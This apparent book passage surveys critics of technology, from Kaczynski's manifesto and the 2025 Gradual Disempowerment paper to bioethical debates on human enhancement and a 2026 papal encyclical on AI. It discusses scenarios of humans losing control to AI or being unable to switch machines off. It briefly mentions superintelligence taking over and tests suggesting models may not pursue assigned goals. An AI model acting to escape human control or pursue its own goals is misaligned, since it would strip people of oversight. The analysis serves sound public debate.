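Kaczynski's argument about regulation is stronger. Railways, power grids and factories fail if people turn up when they feel like it, so he concluded that the rules of modern life come from the needs of such systems rather than from arrogant officials. A workers' state would need the same rules, and labour critics who expect a change of ownership to solve most of the problem have to answer this. But the argument does not show that people were freer before industry, because villages have often policed marriage, worship and dress very closely. Kaczynski replied that old rulers lacked efficient means of enforcing their will. That was true of kings, but neighbours could enforce village rules without keeping records.

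His best example is the car. When cars first appeared, people could still walk if they preferred, and those who bought a car gained a new freedom. As more people drove, governments brought in licences, insurance and traffic rules. Towns spread out until many people lived too far from work and shops to walk, so they had to drive, even though no law required it. Smartphones have become necessary in the same way for people whose banks expect them to have one. Towns do sometimes close streets to cars, but councillors who propose it face opposition from people who have arranged their lives around driving.

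Kaczynski is less convincing on why people cannot keep the good technologies and drop the bad. He pointed to medicine, which relies on chemistry, physics and computing, and on a society rich enough to pay for the equipment. This dependence is a problem for Glendinning's list of technologies to dismantle. But doctors need chemistry as a body of knowledge, and they can do without many of the things chemists make. For example, they stopped giving thalidomide to pregnant women without giving up pharmacology.

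Kaczynski argued that the system should collapse because reform fails, but this conflicts with his premise that nobody can predict the results of a large social change. If that is true, nobody can predict that the fall of industry would make people free. The survivors might live under warlords. Kaczynski answered that it would be better to get rid of the system and take the consequences. He admitted that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world cannot feed its present population without advanced technology. The collapse he wanted would also impose an enormous change on people without their consent, which was his own complaint about technology.

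### Machines that people cannot switch off

In paragraphs 171 to 178 of "Industrial Society and Its Future", Kaczynski, writing as FC, considers what might happen if industrial society survived. He first supposes that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people. In that case, he argues, either people would let the machines make all the decisions, or some people would keep control of them.

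Kaczynski expected people to leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines decided better, and each time this would be reasonable. He thought this would happen without the machines rebelling or anyone deliberately handing over power. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for any human to make well. By then, people would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide.

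If humans kept control of the machines, Kaczynski argued, that control would belong to a small elite that no longer needed anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, and a milder one might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until the rest died out. A kind elite would look after everyone else, find them hobbies and give treatment to anyone who was dissatisfied. Kaczynski accepted that these people might be happy, but compared them to domestic animals. Even if scientists never built such machines, he thought, automating simpler tasks would leave a growing surplus of less able workers.

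These passages reached people who had no sympathy for his revolution. The transhumanist Ray Kurzweil quoted from the manifesto in a 1999 book, and the computer scientist Bill Joy repeated the quotation in an essay the following year.

One gap in the account of drift is that people can pay to keep a skill they rarely use. Airlines still train pilots to fly by hand, although the autopilot does most of the flying. A society that foresaw its dependence on technology could do the same for its officials, engineers and doctors, but a rival that skipped this training would have lower costs.

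Kaczynski's later book, *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), which he wrote in prison, is about this kind of competition. Its basic unit is the "self-propagating system", meaning anything that tends to promote its own survival and spread, such as a species, company, state or criminal gang. Kaczynski argued that natural selection acts on all these systems and, in the short run, favours those that take an immediate advantage with little regard for later consequences.

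Kaczynski illustrates this with a forested region that several rival kingdoms share. Clearing more trees lets a kingdom grow more food and feed more soldiers, so a kingdom that spares its trees for its grandchildren will lose its land to the others before those grandchildren are born. Even if no king is stupid or cruel, only the kingdoms that clear their trees remain, and all of them suffer when the land fails.

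Kaczynski applied this to the whole world. He argued that modern transport and communications let the largest states and companies compete everywhere at once, with tools powerful enough to wreck the planet, leaving no unspoiled region where anyone could start again. He added that when machines can do all useful work, an organisation that still supports people will spend resources on them that its rivals do not. Selection would then favour organisations that eliminate people, perhaps in stages to reduce the risk of revolt.

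Unlike many real neighbours, the kingdoms in his story never talk to each other. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented villages in Switzerland and Japan that shared pastures and forests for centuries without ruining them. The villagers agreed on limits, watched one another and punished people who took too much. Ostrom's cases show that competition for a shared resource need not end in ruin. They are less reassuring about states and global companies, which find it harder to watch one another and have nobody above them to enforce an agreement.

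### The same danger without the revolution

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses economics and political science to describe a similar danger, and cites neither Ellul nor Kaczynski. Safety research usually concentrates on a system that suddenly escapes control. Kulveit and colleagues, who are mostly AI researchers, wanted to know whether people could lose control without such an event.

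Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but only because these institutions cannot run without people. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and because the customer earns money too. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. Kaczynski thought that having to work as part of this system injured people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think it protects them from being ignored.

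Competition removes the protection. Previous machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI may be able to do nearly all mental work, including the work that displaced workers would otherwise move to. A firm that insists on close human oversight will then be slower and more expensive than one that does not, and a state that keeps people in its army and ministries may fall behind its rivals. Young people would have less reason to spend years learning a skill, so employers would find fewer skilled people to hire and turn to AI sooner. Kulveit and colleagues quote the political scientist MacInnes and others as saying that under competitive conditions, "what is effective becomes mandatory". This is close to Ellul's view.

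In his account of dependence, Kaczynski stressed that people could not take back decisions that were too complex for them to understand. Kulveit and colleagues make this point too, but put more weight on bargaining power. Their evidence is the "rentier state", a country funded by oil or similar income that can neglect its citizens because it does not need their taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in the same position. If machines also did its policing, citizens could not count on protests or on soldiers refusing to shoot.

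Norway is an awkward case for this comparison because it has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, though it was a democracy long before it found the oil. The most likely lesson is that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, which is a reason to strengthen them early.

Neither account involves a villain. Kulveit and colleagues add that people as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. These safety researchers therefore agree with neo-Luddite critics who say that a perfectly obedient machine could still do harm.

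They also explain why the usual corrections might fail. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state gives everyone an income from the proceeds. People can buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them, so solving the economic problem has made the political one worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising to make replacement easier. Culture gives less protection than people might hope, since AI companions and entertainers can offer patience and affection that busy people often can't.

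Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people are rich, perhaps richer than today, but decide very little. The paper compares their position to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art than before and reach larger audiences, but are marginal in the states around them. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities. The paper compares these people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by arrangements they do not understand. Kaczynski's comparison of people to domestic animals is very similar, though he would have minded the first outcome almost as much as the second.

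*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kaczynski's drift into dependence requires the same assumption, which deserves more scrutiny than either account gives it. If AI levelled off while it still required people to direct and check it, those people would keep their wages and most of their leverage.

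The remedies are where the two part company. Kaczynski wanted industrial society to end. Kulveit and colleagues want to keep it, and propose:

- measuring how much of the economy and of public decision-making AI controls
- requiring human oversight of critical decisions
- taxing income from AI to support people and pay for human participation
- restricting what AI systems may own
- making democratic procedures faster and more representative
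- developing AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf.

"Gradual Disempowerment" concedes that limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more profit it costs them, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. The paper also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping humans from gradually losing power to AI. The lack of a plan in 2025, when few people had worked on the problem, is weak evidence for Kaczynski's claim that no plan could exist, though he would have taken it as an admission that he was right.

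### Technologies that governments have restrained

Kaczynski's claim about reform is general, so past attempts at restraint can test it. In 1995 he cited society's failure to stop environmental damage as a sign that it could never manage the harder task of protecting freedom from technology. But governments had already agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, under which they phased out nearly all production of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. The layer is slowly recovering, and people kept their refrigerators because manufacturers found substitute gases. Some of the substitutes warmed the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well. These agreements separated a bad technology from a good one, and the separation has lasted, although a pessimist can see a chain of technical fixes, each with its own side effect.

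This was an easy case, since the substitutes were affordable and no country could gain much by cheating. Biological weapons were a harder case. Most states renounced them under a 1972 convention, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, much as one would expect from the story of the forest kingdoms.

Nuclear weapons are a better test because they give their owner an enormous advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade. Nine have them today, and South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections, alliances and threats all helped limit their spread, but the largest powers kept their arsenals.

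These cases refute the claim that nobody can restrain a technology, but not the narrower claim that restraint is very difficult when a technology gives a large advantage to anyone who breaks the agreement. AI seems to be such a technology, and unlike a warhead, it is useful to civilians. But training the most powerful systems takes huge data centres, which are easier to find than a laboratory for growing bacteria. An agreement to limit these systems would be hard to reach and keep, but the record does not show that it is impossible.

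A defender of Kaczynski could reply that he was talking about reform in favour of freedom, and that a treaty on refrigerator gases only keeps industrial society running. Laws that shortened the working day are a better counterexample, because they gave factory workers several more hours a day to use as they chose, within industrial society. He would probably have said that the workers filled those hours with surrogate activities. It is difficult to think of any reform he would have accepted as a counterexample.

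### Why he defended violence, and why others reject it

Kaczynski defended the murders in the manifesto. He argued that without the violence, publishers would probably have rejected the essay, and that even if they had accepted it, the volume of other media would have left it few readers. To make a lasting impression, he wrote, "we've had to kill people". He also believed that an early collapse of industry would prevent something worse.

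The people Kaczynski killed had threatened nobody. A guess about society's distant future cannot justify killing a man for owning a computer shop, and if killing to publicize an argument were acceptable, anyone with a grievance could do the same. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen, who has examined Kaczynski's ethics in detail, rejects the theory because he thinks its premises are highly implausible, though he thinks some of Kaczynski's worries about technology deserve attention.

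Violence also makes little sense on Kaczynski's own theory. If competition drives technology and no individual steers it, a murdered executive's successor will face the same pressures and make much the same decisions. Kaczynski could hope to gain only publicity. He got a great deal of it, but the reaction to the bombings displaced the serious discussion of his ideas he had wanted. Those ideas do not require violence. Anti-Tech Resistance, a group founded in France in 2022, draws on his books and wants to end industrial technology, but it is known only for legal activism.

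AI safety campaigners have a further practical reason to reject violence. They want laws and international agreements, which need the support of voters, officials and some of the engineers who build AI. An attack on one company would frighten those people and leave its competitors working as before.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, with a firebomb. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. According to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, they allege that he travelled to the city intending to kill Altman, set fire to an outside gate, and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

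The writings that prosecutors attribute to the accused differ in subject from Luddite complaints. Henrys reports in *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home* that the US Justice Department described documents that called for crimes against AI executives and investors, with one section title referring to "our impending extinction". The extracts made public do not mention lost jobs, damaged communities or the power process. If they are his, the fear behind them is closer to the one that AI safety researchers study than to Ellul's arguments or the knitters' complaints.

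Two well-known organisations that share this fear condemned the violence: PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Fox LA reports that the accused had been active on a PauseAI online forum two years earlier, and that it was unclear what had led him from talk to the alleged violence. His presence there suggests that he knew the group's ideas, but it is not evidence that the group encouraged him. Altman himself wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked people to calm their language and tactics.

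Police have also considered whether the accused had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout.

On 8 July he appeared in court on the local charges; he also faced federal ones. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. His public defender said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, or treatment in place of prosecution, but the defence was not asking for it at that stage. If the defence is right about his state of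 mind, the documents are a poor guide to what others who fear AI believe.

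## The dispute over human enhancement

Theodore Kaczynski wanted industrial society to collapse, but the writers who gave anti-transhumanism its philosophical form accepted hospitals and computers. They objected mainly to enhancement, the use of medical technology to make healthy people stronger, cleverer, happier or longer-lived. Most of their arguments date from the decade after February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult ewe.

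Three of these critics sat on the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush created in 2001 to advise him. Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who had turned to philosophy, chaired it, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the political philosopher Michael Sandel were members. A fourth critic, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, reached a similar conclusion from liberal premises.

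### Disgust as evidence

Many people who heard about Dolly the cloned sheep called the idea of a human clone repulsive, and few could say why. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an expanded version of a 1997 article, thought they should trust the feeling. He granted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them, but he thought that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. One of his examples is incest between a father and a daughter who both consent. The genetic risks of inbreeding do not explain people's horror, since few would change their minds if the couple were infertile. Kass concluded that the burden of proof is on anyone who dismisses a widespread revulsion as superstition.

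Disgust has a poor record as a moral guide. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, and disgust was surely part of the reason. A strong feeling can alert people to a wrong they cannot yet describe, but they have to examine the feeling to tell whether it is wisdom or prejudice.

Kass partly accepted this, because he went on to give reasons. The scientists who made Dolly had transferred 277 nuclei into eggs to get one live lamb, so the first attempts on humans would be reckless experiments on the children. Even a healthy clone would be the twin of one of his parents, and people would always compare him with the original. Above all, Kass distinguished begetting a child from making one. A couple who beget a child accept whoever arrives, whereas people who clone choose the genes in advance and make the child a product of their design.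 Kass also saw cloning as the beginning of something larger, and in *Preventing a Brave New World* he urged Congress to ban it partly because a ban would give the country some control over technologies that threatened a "post-human" future.

### Enhancements that work as intended

*Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, extended the inquiry to embryo screening, muscle-building genes, slower ageing, and drugs for mood and memory. The Council discussed safety, fairness, access and freedom, but thought the most basic questions would remain even if everyone could use these technologies safely. It found something comic in the complaint that the poor will not get their share of a dehumanising technology, and compared it to a diner's complaint that the food is contaminated and the portions are too small.

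A safer drug would answer the objection that steroids may damage an athlete's heart, but it would not answer the Council's other objections. A woman whose mood lifts because a friend has arrived understands why she is happy. If a pill produces the same feeling, she cannot connect her happiness to anything in her life. Someone who repeatedly faces what frightens them can see how this makes them braver, while a drug that removes fear works on a passive patient and, the Council thought, does not produce courage. A more effective drug would widen the gap between what people feel and what they have done.

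This argument is weaker than it first seems. A good night's sleep also improves a person's mood through chemistry she doesn't understand, and nobody thinks it makes her less herself. The Council itself did not regard a drug that steadies a neurosurgeon's hand as cheating, because the skill still comes from the surgeon. Its objection applies best to drugs that replace an experience or an effort, and much less to those that help people do what they were already trying to do. The Council also noted that its members did not all share every concern.

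It also raises concerns about choices that look harmless one at a time. If most parents give their children a memory drug, those who refuse may look neglectful, and a free choice becomes practically compulsory. Kaczynski had described the same process with cars.

### Equal rights and a shared human nature

In 2004 the magazine Foreign Policy asked eight thinkers which idea, if embraced, would most threaten human welfare. Fukuyama chose transhumanism (Bostrom, 2004, *Transhumanism*). Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, argued that people have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. Long political struggles established that women and black people have this essence and the rights that go with it. In his view, transhumanists want to change this essence, and enhanced people might then claim greater rights than unenhanced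 people.

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama called this essence "Factor X". He meant the whole that reason, language, moral choice, emotion and consciousness form together, rather than any one of them, and he thought this whole depended on human genes.

His other argument is that good and bad traits are linked. He wrote that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and that people without aggression could not defend themselves, so nobody can predict how removing one trait would affect the rest. This argument about side effects would be weaker if geneticists learned to change one trait without disturbing the others. That ability would strengthen the argument about equality, because more effective enhancements would widen the gap between those who had them and those who did not.

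The best-known reply came from Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist who also helped to found research on existential risk. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) distinguished dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence of character. Bostrom saw no reason why posthumans, by which he meant beings with much greater mental powers and indefinitely long healthy lives, could not have both. Western societies gave full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without taking it away from anyone else, so extending respect to new groups does not have to leave less for others.

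But those groups had the same range of abilities as the people who excluded them, while enhanced people would have greater abilities. Bostrom's better point is that modern societies already protect people of very different strength and intelligence under the same laws. Fukuyama could accept this and say it works only because everyone involved is human. Their underlying disagreement is about whether equal rights require a common nature or whether good laws and habits of respect are enough.

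Kass predicted that mastery over human nature would turn people into contented cows, and cited Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a society that manufactures and drugs its citizens. Bostrom answered that Huxley's rulers deliberately stunt most of their subjects, which is the opposite of enhancement. He is right about the novel, but a person could be clever and healthy and still be too easily contented.

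The bioethicist George Annas and two colleagues feared that posthumans and ordinary people would try to exterminate each other. They proposed treating inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. Bostrom expected a continuous range of differently enhanced people rather than two hostile species. He added that the tallest 90% of people could already gang up on the shortest 10%, but they don't do so.

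Being tall gives people very little power over others, so that comparison would fail if the gap in power were enormous. Bostrom considered this case in the same paper. A few beings with vastly superior abilities might be able to take over the planet, and he thought superintelligent machines could raise this concern within a few decades. He wanted the programmer of such a machine to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than not launching it. For ordinary enhancements, he opposed broad bans and would normally let people choose unless their choices harmed others. He asked much more of people who build superintelligence than of people who want to live longer because a single mistake by the builders could affect everyone.

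### Children as gifts

In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) argued that most critics of enhancement had picked the wrong objection. Some say that designing a child takes away her freedom to choose her own future, but no child chooses her genes. Others say that enhanced athletes would have an unfair advantage, but some athletes have always had better genes. Sandel asked instead what would still be wrong if enhancement were safe and available to everyone.

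Michael Sandel argued that human enhancement expresses a drive to master everything, including human nature, and that this drive destroys people's sense that their talents are gifts. He thought parenthood was the clearest case. People choose their friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but they have to love whatever child they get, and this teaches them what the theologian William F. May called "openness to the unbidden". Parents who specified their child's traits would miss that lesson even if the child turned out happy. Sandel did not object to medicine, which in his view lets a child's natural capacities flourish.

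Sandel also expected enhancement to change how people blame and support one another. A coach can now blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, and might one day blame him for being too short. Healthy people share the cost of illness through insurance partly because they do not know who will fall ill. If they could predict this, those with good genes would leave, and premiums would rise for everyone else. Sandel thought that successful people also share their wealth more willingly when they see their talents as luck. If they saw their talents as achievements, they might conclude that the poor deserved to be poor.

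The point about luck works for adults who enhance themselves but badly for designed children. A pianist whose parents chose her genes for musical talent did nothing to earn it, so she has as much reason to feel lucky as any other gifted pianist. Sandel's argument about parents avoids this problem, but it depends on seeing a child as a gift, which is strange if nobody gave it. He conceded that this attitude is partly religious but thought an atheist could share it, and an atheist can certainly be humble about what she did not earn. Catholic writers make a related argument from the value of human limits.

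Defenders of enhancement ask how it differs from private tutors and tennis camps. Sandel replied that they are similar in spirit, which he took as a reason to object to the tutors and camps too. He made a similar argument about eugenics by comparing two sperm banks. The Repository for Germinal Choice, which opened in 1980, aimed to produce children from the sperm of Nobel laureates. California Cryobank aims only to please its customers, whose ideal donor is a six-foot graduate with brown eyes, blond hair and dimples. Sandel thought anyone troubled by the first should be equally troubled by the second, since both turn children into products of deliberate design. But the worst thing about the eugenics of the last century was that governments sterilised people by force, and neither sperm bank did anything like that.

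### Being designed by another person

Habermas usually argued that philosophers should leave questions about how to live to individuals. In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) asked whether philosophers could stay equally silent about changes to the human species. He thought genetic intervention should serve only therapeutic goals and must treat the future child as someone whose consent matters.

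A doctor who corrects a gene for a terrible disease can presume that the child would agree, but parents who choose perfect pitch can't, because she might reasonably not want it. When she grows up, she can challenge and reject the way they raised her, but she can't do the same with the genes they chose. Habermas feared that she would see herself as partly someone else's project rather than the sole author of her life. He thought people can normally regard one another as free equals because nobody designed anybody else's nature. A designed person could never reverse her one-sided relation to her designers.

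A review of *The Future of Human Nature* in *Metapsychology* suggests that Habermas misunderstood how genes shape an organism, since they do not contain a plan for a life. Bostrom added that a girl whose parents chose her genes has as much choice as she would if she had got the same genes by chance, and may have more if they make her healthier or give her more self-control. In the 1970s people made similar predictions about psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation, and those predictions were false. Bostrom also wrote that nobody would ban playing Mozart to pregnant women on the ground that a gifted violinist might one day be upset to learn why she was gifted.

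Counting her options does not fully answer Habermas. A girl whose father chose her height because he wanted a basketball player is as free to ignore basketball as a girl who is tall by chance, but she also knows why he made her tall. Many children already live with such expectations, and many defy them, so this is a reason for concern more than proof of lasting harm. Habermas claimed only that nobody could rule the harm out. His rule about consent is also less restrictive than it looks. Nearly everyone would welcome a stronger immune system or a slightly better memory, and if parents can presume consent to those, the rule allows some enhancements as well as cures.

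### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that many objections to enhancement come from status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. They cite a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with very reliable service and the other with cheaper, less reliable service. Each group could choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second chose the service they already had, while under 6% of each group chose the other group's service.

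The test applies to anything that people can increase or decrease by degrees. Someone who thinks that changing it in one direction would have bad consequences overall is asked about a change in the opposite direction. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level cannot be improved. If they cannot explain this, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Suppose average intelligence is now 100 on some scale, and a critic says that raising it to 105 would make society worse off. Almost nobody thinks lowering it to 95 would be good, so the critic must believe that 100 is better than both 95 and 105.

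It would be quite a coincidence if the present average IQ of 100 were better for society than both a slightly lower and a slightly higher one. Suppose, for simplicity, that one average is best, that averages above and below it are worse in proportion to their distance from it, and that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 130. Then 100 is better than both 95 and 105 only if the best average lies between 97.5 and 102.5, a range of 5 points out of 60, which gives a chance of one in twelve. The critic should also say when the present average became the right one, since American scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in the second half of the twentieth century.

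For a large change, such as to 70 or 130, the chance that 100 is better than both alternatives rises to one in two, because the best average only has to lie between 85 and 115. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. This limits its use against Kass and Fukuyama, who feared small enhancements largely because of where they might lead.

Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to defend the present level of human intelligence. One is that evolution has already produced the best value for a trait. They find this plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, but not for intelligence, because a bigger brain needs more food, which was once scarce but is now plentiful, and because evolution favours reproduction over happiness. Another defence is that change is difficult, which may be a good reason for the United States to keep its old system of measurement.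 Bostrom and Ord reply that societies would have to adapt to cleverer people only once, but would keep the benefits permanently.

The third defence is that the results are unknown. They ask the reader to imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, an extinct relative of ours, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music, so uncertainty can hide gains as well as losses. The example is less reassuring than they intend, because Australopithecus died out and never enjoyed those gains. The last defence is that only benefits to people who will exist anyway should count. But it would be foolish for such people to make themselves less intelligent by eating lead paint, so those who hold this view still have to explain why becoming slightly more intelligent would not benefit those people.

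Bostrom and Ord combined these considerations in a "double reversal test". In their scenario, a poison in the water supply threatens to reduce average intelligence from 100 to 95. Doctors prevent this with a gene therapy that permanently adds 5 points. Years later the poison disappears, and the average is about to rise to 105. If the government should not put poison back in the water to keep the average at 100, then 105 is apparently better than 100, and the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison. A critic can answer that people refuse because poisoning is wrong, whatever they think of 105. Bostrom and Ord accept that poisoning the water and forgoing the therapy may differ morally, but see no difference in their consequences large enough to matter.

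The test does not always favour change. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, cars and buildings for no obvious gain, so people can reasonably reject it. Bostrom and Ord also concede that Sandel may pass the test, because he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children and should have less. The President's Council did worse on ageing. It saw problems with much longer lives and asked whether people had already extended life too far, but said it would not favour shorter lives. It never explained why the present maximum should be about right.

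Kass had faced a similar challenge years earlier, when a friend asked whether he would defend cloning as natural if humans had always reproduced asexually and someone had just invented sex. He answered that asexual creatures could never have become human, because desire for another of one's own kind is the origin of love and social life. His answer meets the test's requirement for a reason, though its biology is open to doubt.

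Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked one way of satisfying it. Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that the inclination to leave things alone probably has some adaptive value, much as Kass said of disgust.

### Keeping what already exists

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different kind of answer in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose a village could replace its old church with a slightly finer one. A villager may value this particular church, not just its beauty, and may also value it because her parents married there. Cohen adds, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given. That idea is close to Sandel's, and in a blog post titled *The Case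 Against Perfection*, Harry (2007) describes coming to Sandel's later book already conservative in Cohen's sense and inclined to agree. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* points out that the bias is not absolute, so a much better church might still justify replacing the old one.

The villager rejects both a finer church and an uglier one. She can admit that the finer one would score 105 against her church's 100 and still object to losing hers. Her position doesn't require the current church to happen to be the best possible, so the reversal test gives no reason to suspect an error. Nebel argues on similar grounds in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that preferring the status quo is sometimes fully rational.

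Philosophers disagree about why. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, favours a version in which the reason for preserving a thing depends on how the choice affects that thing. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, relies on the pain of losing what people are attached to. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who judge acts only by their results can explain many such cases too, by counting a thing's history as part of its value, in which case the new church would not be more valuable.

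This argument is harder to apply to human beings than to churches. Parents who choose an embryo's genes do not destroy an existing child, and an adult whose memory improves still exists afterwards. Conservatives therefore have to say that enhancement threatens something else of value, either human nature as a whole or some part of a person's character. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) develops Cohen's remarks into an argument against enhancement, but concludes that it does not justify a sweeping objection. On ageing, Cohen's bias even seems to favour the transhumanists, because death destroys particular people whom others value. It would be odd for someone who wants to keep what exists to share Kass's view that each generation should accept its own replacement.

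The reversal test is therefore a problem for people who predict bad results from a change in either direction and cannot say why. It does not show that enhancement is good, and it does not refute Sandel's objection to mastery or Habermas's objection to design, because neither is mainly a prediction about results. It does require a conservative like Cohen to say how much benefit he would give up to keep things as they are. Bostrom has written elsewhere about what is lost by delaying useful technology, and cleverer people might, for example, find a cure for dementia sooner. Someone who accepts that and still wants to keep human intelligence as it is has to say how long a wait for the cure would be too long.

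## The Catholic Church on AI and transhumanism

Michael Sandel thought an atheist could regard talents as gifts, but the idea is easier to defend for someone who believes God gave them. The Catholic Church believes this, and its objections to transhumanism and to much of the AI industry start from that belief. *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"; Leo XIV, 2026) states these objections most fully. It is an encyclical, a formal letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching in numbered paragraphs.

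Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the letter in which Pope Leo XIII responded to the Industrial Revolution by defending a living wage and the right of workers to organise.

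### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo XIV opens with two building projects from the Bible. In paragraph 7, the people of Babel, who share one language and one technology, build a tower to make a name for themselves and end up unable to understand one another. In paragraph 8, Nehemiah returns to a ruined Jerusalem, gives each family a stretch of the city wall to rebuild, and listens to their concerns. Leo wants people to develop AI the way those families rebuilt the wall. He worries that they will repeat Babel because private companies, some with more resources than many governments, now drive most new technology.

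Paragraphs 92 to 96 describe the way of thinking Leo blames, which his predecessor, Pope Francis, called the "technocratic paradigm". In this way of thinking, people decide personal, social and economic questions by efficiency, control and profit alone. For example, the manager of a care home might measure how many residents a nurse washes in an hour, and then buy a machine that washes more. The decision would ignore the nurse's conversation with residents because the manager never measured it, even though nobody in the home had decided it was worthless.

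Jacques Ellul described something very similar, but he thought competition left people little real choice. In paragraph 4, Leo calls technology a human reality linked to people's freedom and denies that it is inherently hostile to humanity. He therefore expects more from laws and a change of outlook than Ellul did.

### The Vatican's note of January 2025

Leo could build on *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that two Vatican departments issued with Francis's approval. It distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". In the functional sense that engineers use, a machine is intelligent if it gives the right answers, however it arrives at them. The Vatican argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions and relationships with other people and with God. A footnote adds that even a future system that seemed truly intelligent would be intelligent only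 in the functional sense.

Parts of the note are close to safety research. In paragraph 44 the Vatican observes that it is hard to follow how very deep neural networks reach their answers, and therefore hard to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. In paragraph 45 it warns that human control may weaken as systems become better at learning independently, but it also states that AI systems ultimately pursue the goals humans assign them. Safety researchers doubt this, and the tests that Højmark and colleagues ran on o3 give some support to their doubt.

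Paragraph 101 of the note mentions existential risk by name, in a discussion of weapons. The Vatican argues that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines that destroy on a large scale. It reports some AI researchers' fear that such technology could threaten humanity's survival, and says this danger "demands serious attention". In the next paragraph it calls the misuse of AI by malicious people more immediate and pressing. That may well be right, but a less urgent danger can still be the larger one, and the note does not compare their size.

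### What Leo and Olah think AI systems are

Before he discusses AI in detail, Leo warns in paragraph 98 that statements about AI go out of date quickly and that even the people who design these systems have only a limited understanding of how they work. He writes that developers "cultivate" an AI more than they build it, because they create a framework within which the intelligence grows. The AI safety argument starts from the same fact about training. Leo concludes that people need both more scientific research and more moral and spiritual discernment.

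Chris Olah, who spoke at the launch, does that kind of research. He co-founded Anthropic and leads its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Fortune (2026) describes him as a self-declared atheist and a billionaire. In his speech, which Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he admitted that every leading AI company, including his own, works under pressures from money, geopolitics, pride and ambition that can conflict with doing the right thing. He therefore wanted critics whom those pressures could not sway.

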